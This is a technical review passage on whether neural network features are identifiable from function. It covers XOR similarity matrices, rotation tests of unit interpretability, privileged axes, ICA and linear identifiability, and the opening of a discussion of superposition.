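Theiss and colleagues illustrated the problem with XOR, a standard test in which a network receives two inputs, each −1 or 1, and must output 1 if their signs differ and 0 if they match. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units from different random starting weights, and 296 reached almost zero error. These fell into six clusters of 88, 83, 34, 34, 32 and 25 networks. The solutions in three clusters use only the difference between the inputs, x₂ − x₁, and those in the other three use only their sum. All six solutions are correct on the four training inputs, but their outputs differ elsewhere, so they compute different functions.

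The table shows one solution from each family, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers. The last column adds a third unit to the difference network.

| Input | Answer | Difference network | Sum network | Difference network plus a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 3) |
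| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1, 6) |

The difference network produces 0.5 when the answer is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0, with outgoing weights of 2 and −1 and an added constant of 0.5. The sum network produces the same four outputs with weights of 1 and −2 and a constant of −0.5.

The four inputs form six pairs. In order (first input with second, first with third, and so on), the pairs have inner products of 0, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 2 in the difference network, and 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 in the sum network. The correlation between these lists is −0.03. The inner products can also differ between networks from the same family. The correlation between the difference network and its mirror image, which was also among the six solutions, is −0.66.

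These comparisons involve different functions, but adding the third unit produces the same effect without changing the function. The unit copies the first unit of the sum network at three times the strength and has an outgoing weight of 0, so the enlarged difference network gives the same output as before for every input. The enlarged network's six inner products are 0, 2, 1, 9, 18 and 20. They correlate at only 0.08 with those of the original difference network, which computes the same function, and at 0.99 with those of the sum network, which computes a different one. Theiss and colleagues built their example in the same way, by adding a unit from the opposite family, duplicating it and scaling up both copies.

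The example proves that the double dissociation is possible in nonlinear networks, but not that it is common. It uses only six pairs, and the extra unit was deliberately constructed. The correlations also leave out the two largest clusters of solutions, which contain 171 of the 296 successful networks. In the idealised versions of those solutions, the inner product of any two different inputs is 0, so there is no variation to correlate.

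### Why the freedom grows with width

A wider layer has room for more auxiliary features. Theiss and colleagues considered how well a network's similarity matrix can correlate with a fixed reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings, while the network's function stays the same. They proved that for ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations widens with every added unit until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the stimuli and the reference matrix, but not on the function.

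The range is widest when the inputs are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others, even if weights can be negative. This is usually true when each input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and there are no more inputs than numbers in each list. The correlation with any reference matrix can then be made arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For P inputs, at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the smallest possible network are needed, or 7,139 for 120 photographs.

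Some geometries can be impossible when the stimuli do depend on one another. Suppose the inputs are the numbers −1, 0 and 1. Any ReLU unit that is active for both −1 and 1 must also be active for 0, and its activation there is the average of the other two. So the inner product between the hidden activations for −1 and 1 can't exceed the average of their inner products with the activations for 0. If people judged the two extremes to be alike and the middle to be unrelated to either, no ReLU network with one hidden layer could have a similarity matrix that correlated positively with their judgments.

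### Small weights in nonlinear networks

As in linear networks, requiring the smallest sum of squared weights removes much of this freedom. Auxiliary features disappear because they add to the sum without contributing to the output. The requirement also sets the strength of each essential feature, because the sum is smallest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal overall size. Features that contribute more to the function then have a larger effect on the similarity matrix.

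The function can leave open which side of each kink the units are active on. Theiss and colleagues give a condition that is sufficient to settle this in ReLU networks. The incoming weights of each essential feature, multiplied by its total outgoing weights, form a table. Suppose none of these tables is a weighted sum of the others, and the layer is wide enough for the weights to be as small as any width allows. Then all networks that compute the function with weights this small have the same similarity matrix. Adding units doesn't change this matrix.

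A simple tent-shaped function fails the condition. Its output is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two sets of three units can produce it:

- ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − x) − 2 ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1)

Rescaling either network to minimize the sum of its squared weights, including biases, gives the same total of 4 + 4√2, or about 9.66. For an input of 2, all three units are active in the first network and zero in the second, so the two similarity matrices differ. Networks with six or more units can also combine the two arrangements in any proportion without changing this total, so infinitely many similarity matrices are possible even with the smallest weights.

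All six XOR solutions meet the condition, so each of the six functions has a unique matrix. But scaling the weights to the lowest cost still leaves the difference and sum networks with a correlation of −0.03. Only one unit in each network contributes to the inner products between different inputs, so scaling that unit doesn't change the correlation.

Choosing the function with the smallest weights doesn't identify a single set of hidden features either, because two of the six functions tie. With outputs of equal strength, the lowest possible weight penalty is 4 for these two and about 7.46 for the other four. In one of the two, each hidden unit is active for one of the inputs whose answer is 1, and both units are at zero when the answer is 0. In the other, each unit is active for one of the inputs whose answer is 0, and both are at zero when the answer is 1. Training found these two functions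 most often, which fits a preference for small weights, but a network could still end up with either one.

### Whether training favours these solutions

The best-understood way to get a network with small weights is to start training with small weights. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed linear networks that learn which properties belong to which items, such as that a canary can fly. They used singular value decomposition to divide the training data into dimensions. Each dimension pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties and has a strength, S. Broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, tend to be stronger than fine ones.

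A network that starts with small weights learns these dimensions in stages. McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe, in *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, give the formula for how strongly the network represents a dimension at time t:

s(t) = S e^(2St/τ) / (e^(2St/τ) − 1 + S/s₀)

Here s₀ is the small starting strength and τ depends on the learning rate. If s₀ is 0.01, a dimension with a strength of 4 is half learned at about 0.75τ, and one with a strength of 1 at about 2.3τ.

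At the end of learning, the hidden activations are approximately H = V√S Qᵀ. The columns of V are the patterns across items, S is a diagonal matrix of their strengths, and Q is a rotation that depends on the random starting weights. Q cancels in the matrix of similarities between items, HHᵀ = VSVᵀ. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found that two networks with different small starting weights developed units with different responses but had nearly identical similarity matrices. Two networks with large starting weights learned the same function but differed in both their units' responses and their similarity matrices.

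In the one-unit network above, the starting weights affect the hidden activation that the network learns. If training takes very small steps, the difference between the two squared weights stays constant. Starting weights of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore end up very close to 2 and 2, while starting weights of 0 and 3 end up at about 1.23 and 3.24. The product is 4 in both cases, but the hidden activation is about 2 times the input in the first case and about 1.23 times the input in the second. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) describes the same rule for larger linear networks, in which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant.

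Even when networks agree up to a rotation, the dimensions they share need not be psychological features. McClelland and colleagues analysed people's ratings of how well 85 properties applied to 50 mammals. The dimensions from singular value decomposition, which a linear network would learn, were hard to interpret. Interpretable dimensions, such as aquatic versus land animals and predators versus prey, emerged only from a variant that favours dimensions involving few properties.

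Weight decay pushes a linear network towards the solution with the smallest weights, while the random noise in ordinary training pushes it towards a different one. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Ziyin and Chuang model the resulting noise as a penalty on large adjustments. They prove that in deep linear networks, if the errors in the training answers are independent of the inputs, this penalty selects solutions in which every hidden layer has the same similarity matrix, up to an overall scale. The matrices match even between two networks with different widths and depths whose inputs are different invertible recombinations of the same data. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* reports such a match between two independently trained deep linear networks that received randomly transformed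 images of digits.

Weight decay breaks this agreement, because the smallest-weight solution depends on how the inputs are encoded. Training without noise or weight decay also breaks it, because the result depends on the starting weights. Different training pressures therefore favour different geometries, so knowing that training favours simple solutions is not enough to predict a network's geometry, even in the linear case.

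The evidence from ordinary nonlinear networks is mixed. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) changed only the random starting weights of image-recognition networks. The networks classified images about equally well but differed substantially in their middle and later layers. By contrast, *Visual perception of liquids* reports that 100 networks with different starting weights and training orders developed very similar activity, especially in the first layer. It measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts each unit's average activation, then compares two networks' similarity matrices and gives a score of 1 if they match up to scale. The first-layer scores were only slightly below 1. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks, layers and measures. Ziyin and Chuang put the typical CKA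 score at only about 0.2 across the more varied models used to test whether large networks converge on a common representation.

### Deep nonlinear networks and transformers

None of these results establishes what an ordinary deep network's function determines about its hidden layers. Theiss and colleagues prove their theorems for networks with one hidden layer, and they don't claim that their catalogue includes every way of computing the same function. In deep networks, later layers can sometimes compensate for changes in earlier ones, so that the function stays the same. These results also don't prove that training a deep nonlinear network leads to the smallest weights for its function, or that those weights would give a unique similarity matrix.

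Some researchers argue that networks will still converge because harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues reply that networks usually grow along with their tasks. A harder task may require more essential features, but a larger network can still have plenty of spare units for auxiliary ones.

Part of the linear theory applies to transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers use two tables of weights, called query and key weights, to set how much each word draws on the others. These tables affect the output only through their product. Ziyin and Chuang note that one equation in their proof, which balances the training adjustments to two neighbouring tables, therefore holds for the query and key weights. But the later steps, which show that the similarity matrices match, require a linear network, so the proof doesn't extend to a whole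 transformer.

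## Tests of whether individual units are special

Algebraically, other weighted sums could replace a layer's units, but it does not follow that training produces arbitrary units. If the units were arbitrary, they would be no easier to interpret than directions chosen at random. Researchers can test this prediction by rotating a trained layer's activations and checking whether the new axes still track recognisable things. An early test seemed to confirm the prediction, but most later ones have not.

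### Units and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) identified which images outside the training set most activated individual units, then did the same for random directions. In both a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. For example, one random direction in the digit network appeared to pick out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual units were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

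This conclusion rested on looking at rows of images and judging whether they had something in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgment with a count. They combined several image collections in which labels mark where each of 1,197 concepts appears, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They studied convolutional layers and treated each channel as one unit, which has an activation at every place in the image. Their procedure for matching a unit to a concept has five steps:

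1. Show the network every image and record the unit's activation at each place.
2. Find the level that these activations exceed only 0.5% of the time.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above that level.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the marked region and the labelled region, and divide by the number that lie in either. This ratio is called intersection over union.
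5. Take the concept with the highest ratio, and call the unit a detector for it if the ratio exceeds 0.04.

If a unit marks 100 pixels, a lamp covers 100 and the two regions share 50, the ratio is 50/150, or 0.33. The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it when about 8% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

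Human raters also checked the labels. For units in AlexNet's fifth layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the collection had few suitable words for simple patterns.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet that classified scenes. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. If the unit axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many did.

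The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one for scenes and one for objects, and the count fell in both. To check that a network could learn from rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues also kept the lower layers fixed and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

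One of their examples may explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference, because it shows that a few top images can make a direction look like a better detector than it is. After the rotation, the top images for the best head detector looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset that detector matched heads less well than a single unit did.

The count is biased because it excludes directions that detect something outside the 1,197 concepts. It also compares units only with random directions, so it does not show whether some other set of axes would score higher than the units.

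### Layers without an activation function

A ReLU prevents a network from freely rotating its units, so Godfrey and colleagues expected the unit axes to be special only in layers with a ReLU. They repeated the rotation experiment on three ImageNet classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU after each residual addition, rotation reduced the share of interpretable units, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, the share stayed about the same. The share rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point.

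The modified ResNet gives the better-controlled comparison, because ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in other ways too. However, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer detectors before rotation, so there were fewer to lose.

The rise in ConvNeXt doesn't fit the idea that the axes are arbitrary either. If no direction were special, rotation should leave the share roughly unchanged. The rise suggests that ConvNeXt's units differ from random directions in being harder to match with labelled concepts. Godfrey and colleagues saw a similar rise in a layer inside one of the modified ResNet's residual blocks.

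The location of the rotation also matters. Zhou and colleagues rotated activations after the ReLU, where the next layer's weights can undo the change. Godfrey and colleagues rotated the sums entering a ReLU in a small image classifier, then retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. The network lost considerably more accuracy than when they only renumbered and rescaled the units.

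But a ReLU doesn't guarantee interpretable units. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which keeps each unit's inputs in a standard range during training. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the units detected substantially fewer concepts. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

### Units and fitted directions

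A harder test compares units with directions that an algorithm has chosen to suit the data. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) did this without recruiting participants in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They scored each direction by how similar the five images that activated it most were, using another image network to compute the similarity. To check this measure, they used answers from an earlier experiment in which people saw images that strongly activated a unit and chose which of two new images would do the same. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure predicted these answers with a score of up to 0.71 for early layers, and less well for later ones. They therefore concentrated on an early layer of a ResNet-50, with 256 units.

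Klindt and colleagues found directions with k-means, which sorts images into groups with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than the units and higher than directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few learned directions. The score has arbitrary units, so the size of the advantage is hard to interpret. The comparison also favours k-means, because k-means groups images that the network represents alike and the score rewards groups of similar images. They also found a gap between units and k-means directions in untrained networks, so learning can't account for all of it.

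Most sums of two units scored lower than the better unit in the pair, but a good fraction scored higher. Units that were already clear gained least, which suggests that some units lie close to a clear direction and others don't. K-means directions also scored higher than single recording sites in two sets of recordings from monkeys' visual cortex (449 sites and 159 neurons), though again no people judged the results.

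Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, recruited 560 participants for three experiments and analysed answers from the 393 who passed the practice and attention checks. The experiments used 80 units from throughout a ResNet-50. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's activations as sums of ten directions, with no negative weights. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

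Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on units or all on directions. Each trial showed nine images with high activation, nine with low activation and two new images. The participant had to choose the new image that shared visual elements with the high-activation set, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct with directions | Correct with units | Odds ratio |
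|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 138 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 1.6 |
| Low-activation images matched by category | 133 | 85.1% | 76.2% | 2.5 |
| Synthetic images added | 122 | 80.0% | 74.1% | 1.5 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with directions to the odds with units. It comes from a regression that accounts for variation between participants and between units. All three differences were statistically significant, the first only narrowly (p = 0.04).

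The second experiment addressed a possible shortcut. If the high-activation images all show fish and the others show dogs, people can answer by category without noticing the feature. Matching the categories widened the gap between directions and units, but the change was not statistically significant. Colin and colleagues also think the matching only partly removed the shortcut.

In all three experiments, the advantage of directions was larger in deeper layers. The network also seemed to depend more on directions than on units, since setting a direction's activation to zero lowered the network's score for an image more than doing the same to a unit, except in the earliest group of layers.

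Colin and colleagues caution that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, and that people can group images correctly without understanding what unites them. Even so, participants did far better than chance with units. Together with the rotation experiments, this suggests that units are typically clearer than random directions but less clear than directions fitted for the purpose. The evidence for that ranking is indirect, because Bau and colleagues used a different measure from Colin and colleagues.

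### Whether the same axes recur

If the axes are arbitrary, they should also differ from one network to the next. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks based on AlexNet from different starting weights. The networks reached nearly identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another that had the most strongly correlated activations across the ImageNet validation images.

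Average correlations between paired units were highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. Many units therefore had a near-perfect counterpart, which would be very unlikely if each network's axes were a random rotation of the other's, but some had none. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one represents human faces with six units and the other with five, at least one unit has no counterpart.

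They concluded that the networks shared small spaces, each spanned by a group of units, but not the exact axes within those spaces. They could often predict a unit from a few units in the other network, so the mixing seems to happen within small groups rather than across the whole layer. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) used a stricter mathematical definition of when two groups of units span the same space, and found less similarity between networks than researchers generally expected.

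In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) also found a partial match, using a method that allows some units to remain unmatched. In image classifiers, the images that most excited well-matched units were similar across networks, while those for unmatched units were not. They also applied the method to brain scans of people looking at photographs, matching voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. The voxels without a good match tended to be those with unreliable responses, so some of the apparent mismatch between people is measurement noise.

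Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, make the broadest claim. They report consistent axes between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much of the representation these axes cover.

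Other work on the brain suggests that matches between individual units may cover only a small part of what people share. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share many dimensions of visual activity, but that most of these appear only after each person's data is rotated separately. Only about the first ten dimensions had a shared location in the brain. This doesn't fully test whether individual voxels match, because two people could have voxels with the same responses in different places, and imperfect alignment of their anatomy could hide some matches. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that very different image networks share a core set of dimensions, and that these are the ones most similar to activity in the human brain. But these dimensions are directions in each network's space, so networks can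 share them without sharing units.

### Why unit axes become special

The leading architectural explanation is the activation function. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that it can force two networks to have matching units. Suppose that, in each of two successive layers, a linear recombination plus constants turns the inputs to one network's activation functions into those of the other without losing information. A linear recombination can't remove the bend in a ReLU unit's activation, so if the bend affects the next layer, the other network must have a unit that bends in the same place. The two units are then the same except for scale.

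The guarantee is stronger for harder tasks. If no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than m such units in a layer of d units, at least m/d of the layer's units must match. For example, if a task needs 200 of a layer's 256 units, at least 78% of the layer's units must match.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that agreement at the final layer usually spreads back through the earlier ones, but only in networks without redundant units. Theiss and colleagues show how much changes when a network has room for spare and duplicate units. Yamins and Nayebi don't settle whether real networks and brains have little enough redundancy for the theorem to apply, but the units that Li and colleagues couldn't match suggest that ordinary networks don't fully meet its conditions.

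In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether special axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. At every layer they tested, the matching networks classified images more accurately (p < 0.0001), and the gap was wider in deeper layers. But their measure of alignment also depends on what the layer represents as a whole, so networks trained to avoid the reference axes may also have lost useful information. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the axes.

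Activation functions can't explain every case of special units. In a transformer, no activation function acts on the residual stream, the running total built up by the residual connections. Yamins and Nayebi's result about matching axes covers the branches that feed into this stream but not the stream itself. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, still found special units in layers of this kind.

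Researchers used weighted sums of a network's units to predict one person's brain scans, then repeated the prediction with only the units that had the largest weights. If a few units carry most of the relevant information, the prediction should remain good. They ran the same test after randomly rotating the activations, which does not change the prediction from the full layer. In several image transformers, a small set of original units predicted the scans better than an equally small set of rotated axes. In some, the units did as well as principal components, the axes along which the activations vary most.

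The effect also depended on training. Transformers with the same architecture had more specialised units when they learned from image captions or unlabelled images than when they learned ImageNet categories, so the architecture alone can't be the cause.

Robinson and Bonner point to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, as the leading candidate. Many optimisers set the size of each weight's next adjustment from a separate record of its recent ones, which makes the result depend on the axes. Suppose plain gradient descent would change the weights from one input to two units by 3 and 1. A simplified optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount would change them by 1 and 1. In axes rotated by 45°, the plain changes are 2.83 and −1.41, so the simplified optimiser would make changes of 1 and −1, which are 1.41 and 0 in the original axes. Plain gradient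 descent would take the same step in either set of axes.

An optimiser of this kind can therefore favour the unit axes even where the architecture doesn't. Robinson and Bonner didn't test this explanation, and they note that researchers haven't agreed on the cause.

### Special for the network and meaningful to people

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that unit axes are always arbitrary. But a basis can be privileged for a network's computation even if its axes are not properties that people use. Neither a ReLU nor an optimiser has any connection to human categories. In a ReLU layer, units for overall formidability and relative fierceness would be just as privileged as units for size and fierceness.

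Finding the same unit in two networks doesn't show that it matches a psychological feature, because the unit can track something people ignore. Network Dissection comes closer, since it compares units with concepts that humans have labeled. However, people can name the lamps that a unit detects, but may or may not use them when judging how similar two rooms are.

The concepts that units detect also depend on details of the network and its task. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's fifth layer, after simplifying the layers above it, the layer's units detected many more concepts, but accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, even though colour is a property that people use. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise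 scenes, one unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, although the ReLU privileged the same axis throughout.

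## Assumptions that single out one set of axes

Another way to choose a set of axes is to make assumptions about the features. A researcher might assume that the true features vary independently, or that only a few of them are present in any one stimulus. If exactly one set of axes fits both the data and the assumptions, the features are identifiable. Some assumptions seem strong enough to guarantee this but still leave more than one possible set of axes.

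### Independent sources

Suppose each stimulus has hidden properties s, called sources, and we record only linear combinations of them, x = As. We know x, but neither s nor A. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover both by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when this works.

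It fails if the sources are Gaussian, meaning their values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. For two independent Gaussian sources with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the probability density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). The density depends only on how far the point (s₁, s₂) is from the origin, so a rotation doesn't change it, and the rotated sources are also independent and Gaussian. If size and fierceness were sources of this kind, overall formidability and relative fierceness would fit the data equally well, however many animals we measured. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Apart from their means, ten Gaussian variables are described by 55 distinct variances and covariances, which are too few to determine the 100 unknown entries of A.

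Other distributions lack this symmetry. Suppose size and fierceness are each either −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. After a 45° rotation, animals whose two values match are at (±1.41, 0), and animals whose values differ are at (0, ±1.41). The rotated values are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because whenever one is zero the other isn't. Assuming independence therefore rules out the rotated axes, which the covariance matrix alone could not do.

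In general, ICA determines the sources up to their order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. After a standard rescaling of the data, the only freedom left in A is a rotation. If the recombined variables are also independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one term per variable, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. ADAᵀ must therefore be diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of the sources' log densities. For Gaussian sources with equal variance, D is the same multiple of the identity matrix everywhere, so every rotation meets the condition. For non-Gaussian sources, the second derivatives vary from point to point. At a point where they all differ, only reordering the sources and flipping their signs meets the condition.

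This uniqueness disappears if the sources can combine nonlinearly, so that x = f(s) for any smooth function f that loses no information. A construction that Darmois published in 1952 shows why. People's heights and weights are correlated, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile has the same distribution at every height, so it is independent of height. We could also start with weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight, or start with a smooth mixture of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent components. We can then stretch each axis to give its component any distribution we like, so assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian no longer singles out one pair. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999.

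In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) apply the same point to disentanglement, which means training networks so that each dimension tracks one factor in the data, such as an object's colour or position. They prove that two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the distribution of the data unchanged. A method that learns only from unlabelled data therefore can't identify the true set of factors.

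To see how much this matters in practice, they trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six strengths of each method's main penalty, seven collections of simple images and 50 random seeds, which set a network's starting weights. They scored each model on six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

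They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The settings that scored best on one image collection matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another collection only 59.3% of the time.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Success then depends on assumptions that match the data, and they argue that researchers should state these assumptions openly. Some assumptions are known to work for nonlinear ICA. In a time series, for example, the components must be independent across time delays as well as at each moment, which rules out many of the alternatives. Changes in the sources' distributions between known segments of the data can also help. Under suitable versions of these assumptions, ICA recovers each component separately, though possibly transformed by some function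 of its own value. It might recover the logarithm of size, but not a mixture of size and fierceness.

### Networks that agree up to a linear recombination

A network that learns to predict labels has more to go on than one that learns from unlabelled data. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied a family of networks that includes many image classifiers and language models. These networks turn the final hidden layer into probabilities by the formula

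p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′))

Here f(x) is the list of activations of the final layer's M units for the input x, and g(y) is a list of M weights for the answer y. The sum runs over all possible answers y′, which are categories in an image classifier and possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model such as GPT-2.

Suppose two networks of this form give the same probabilities for every input. The ratio between the probabilities of any two answers, a and b, is then also the same in both. The denominators cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

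(g₁(a) − g₁(b))ᵀf₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))ᵀf₂(x)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two networks. Every pair of answers gives one equation like this. For M pairs, the differences between the weights form the columns of two square matrices, L₁ and L₂, and the equations become L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x). If both matrices are invertible, then f₁(x) = Af₂(x), where A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ. Because A is made up entirely of weights, the same A works for every input.

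For final layers, this is the converse of the earlier cancellation argument. If two networks with final layers of the same width give the same probabilities, their final layers can differ only by an invertible recombination A, however different the earlier layers are. But A need not be a rotation, so the theorem does not determine what the units track or which stimuli the layer represents as similar.

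The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 possible answers. Language models usually meet this condition easily, because their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. Image classifiers often have too few categories. A final layer with 4,096 units would need at least 4,097, but ImageNet classifiers typically have only 1,000.

Roeder and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each layer to its main principal components, then looked for weighted sums in one model that correlated strongly with weighted sums in another. The final layers matched better than three earlier layers did, as one would expect from the theory. The test is only suggestive, because the four models don't give identical probabilities and their final layers have different widths.

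Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether networks that approximately agree must have similar final layers depends on how one measures agreement. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two networks' probabilities, weighting each answer by its probability in the first network, so unlikely answers barely affect it. If one network gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, that answer adds only about 0.000014 to the divergence. But its logit, or raw score, differs by about 13.8 relative to the other answers' logits, and a difference that large can require very different final layers. Two networks can therefore have an arbitrarily small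 KL divergence even though no linear recombination brings their final layers close together.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore use the logit distance, d. Its square is the squared difference between two networks' logits, summed over the answers and averaged over the inputs. They prove that

mean correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. The mean correlation is an average over M matched pairs of weighted sums, one from each network, and it equals 1 when each final layer is a linear recombination of the other. A small logit distance therefore guarantees that the final layers are nearly linear recombinations of each other.

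A small KL divergence gives such a guarantee only if every probability stays above some minimum, τ. Then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. If τ is 0.0001, the multiplier is about 3.4 million, so the guarantee is almost useless in practice.

They tested the difference by training student networks to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. The teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes of bird, and its final layer of ten units also encoded 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The table shows how well each network identified the classes, how well a linear readout of its final layer identified the attributes, and its mean correlation with the teacher.

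| Network | Classes correct | Attributes correct | Correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right. The student trained on KL divergence classified the birds as well as the others, but it lost nearly all the linearly readable information about their attributes.

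Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so it offers the same weak guarantee. Some studies still find that ordinary training produces linearly related networks. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, such as what happens early in training, may explain this. They have not yet run the experiment on language models.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

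If features are unique only up to a linear recombination, singling out one set of axes takes a further assumption. The most popular is sparsity, which assumes that each stimulus contains only a few of the possible features. A photograph might show an elephant and a ball, but not most of the thousands of other things a network can recognise.

Sparsity would also let a layer represent more features than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For a layer with M units and N features, where N is greater than M, the activations are h = Φz. The vector z lists the strengths of the features, and each column of Φ is one feature's direction. If the hypothesis is right, no basis can match all the features one-to-one, because a basis for the layer has only M axes.

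When a layer has more features than units, different combinations of features can produce the same activations. Suppose a layer of two units has the direction (1, 0) for size, (0, 1) for fierceness and (0.71, 0.71) for "big predator". The activations (2, 2) could mean a size of 2 and a fierceness of 2, or a "big predator" strength of 2.83 and nothing else. Under a preference for sparse explanations, the second is chosen because it uses one feature instead of two.

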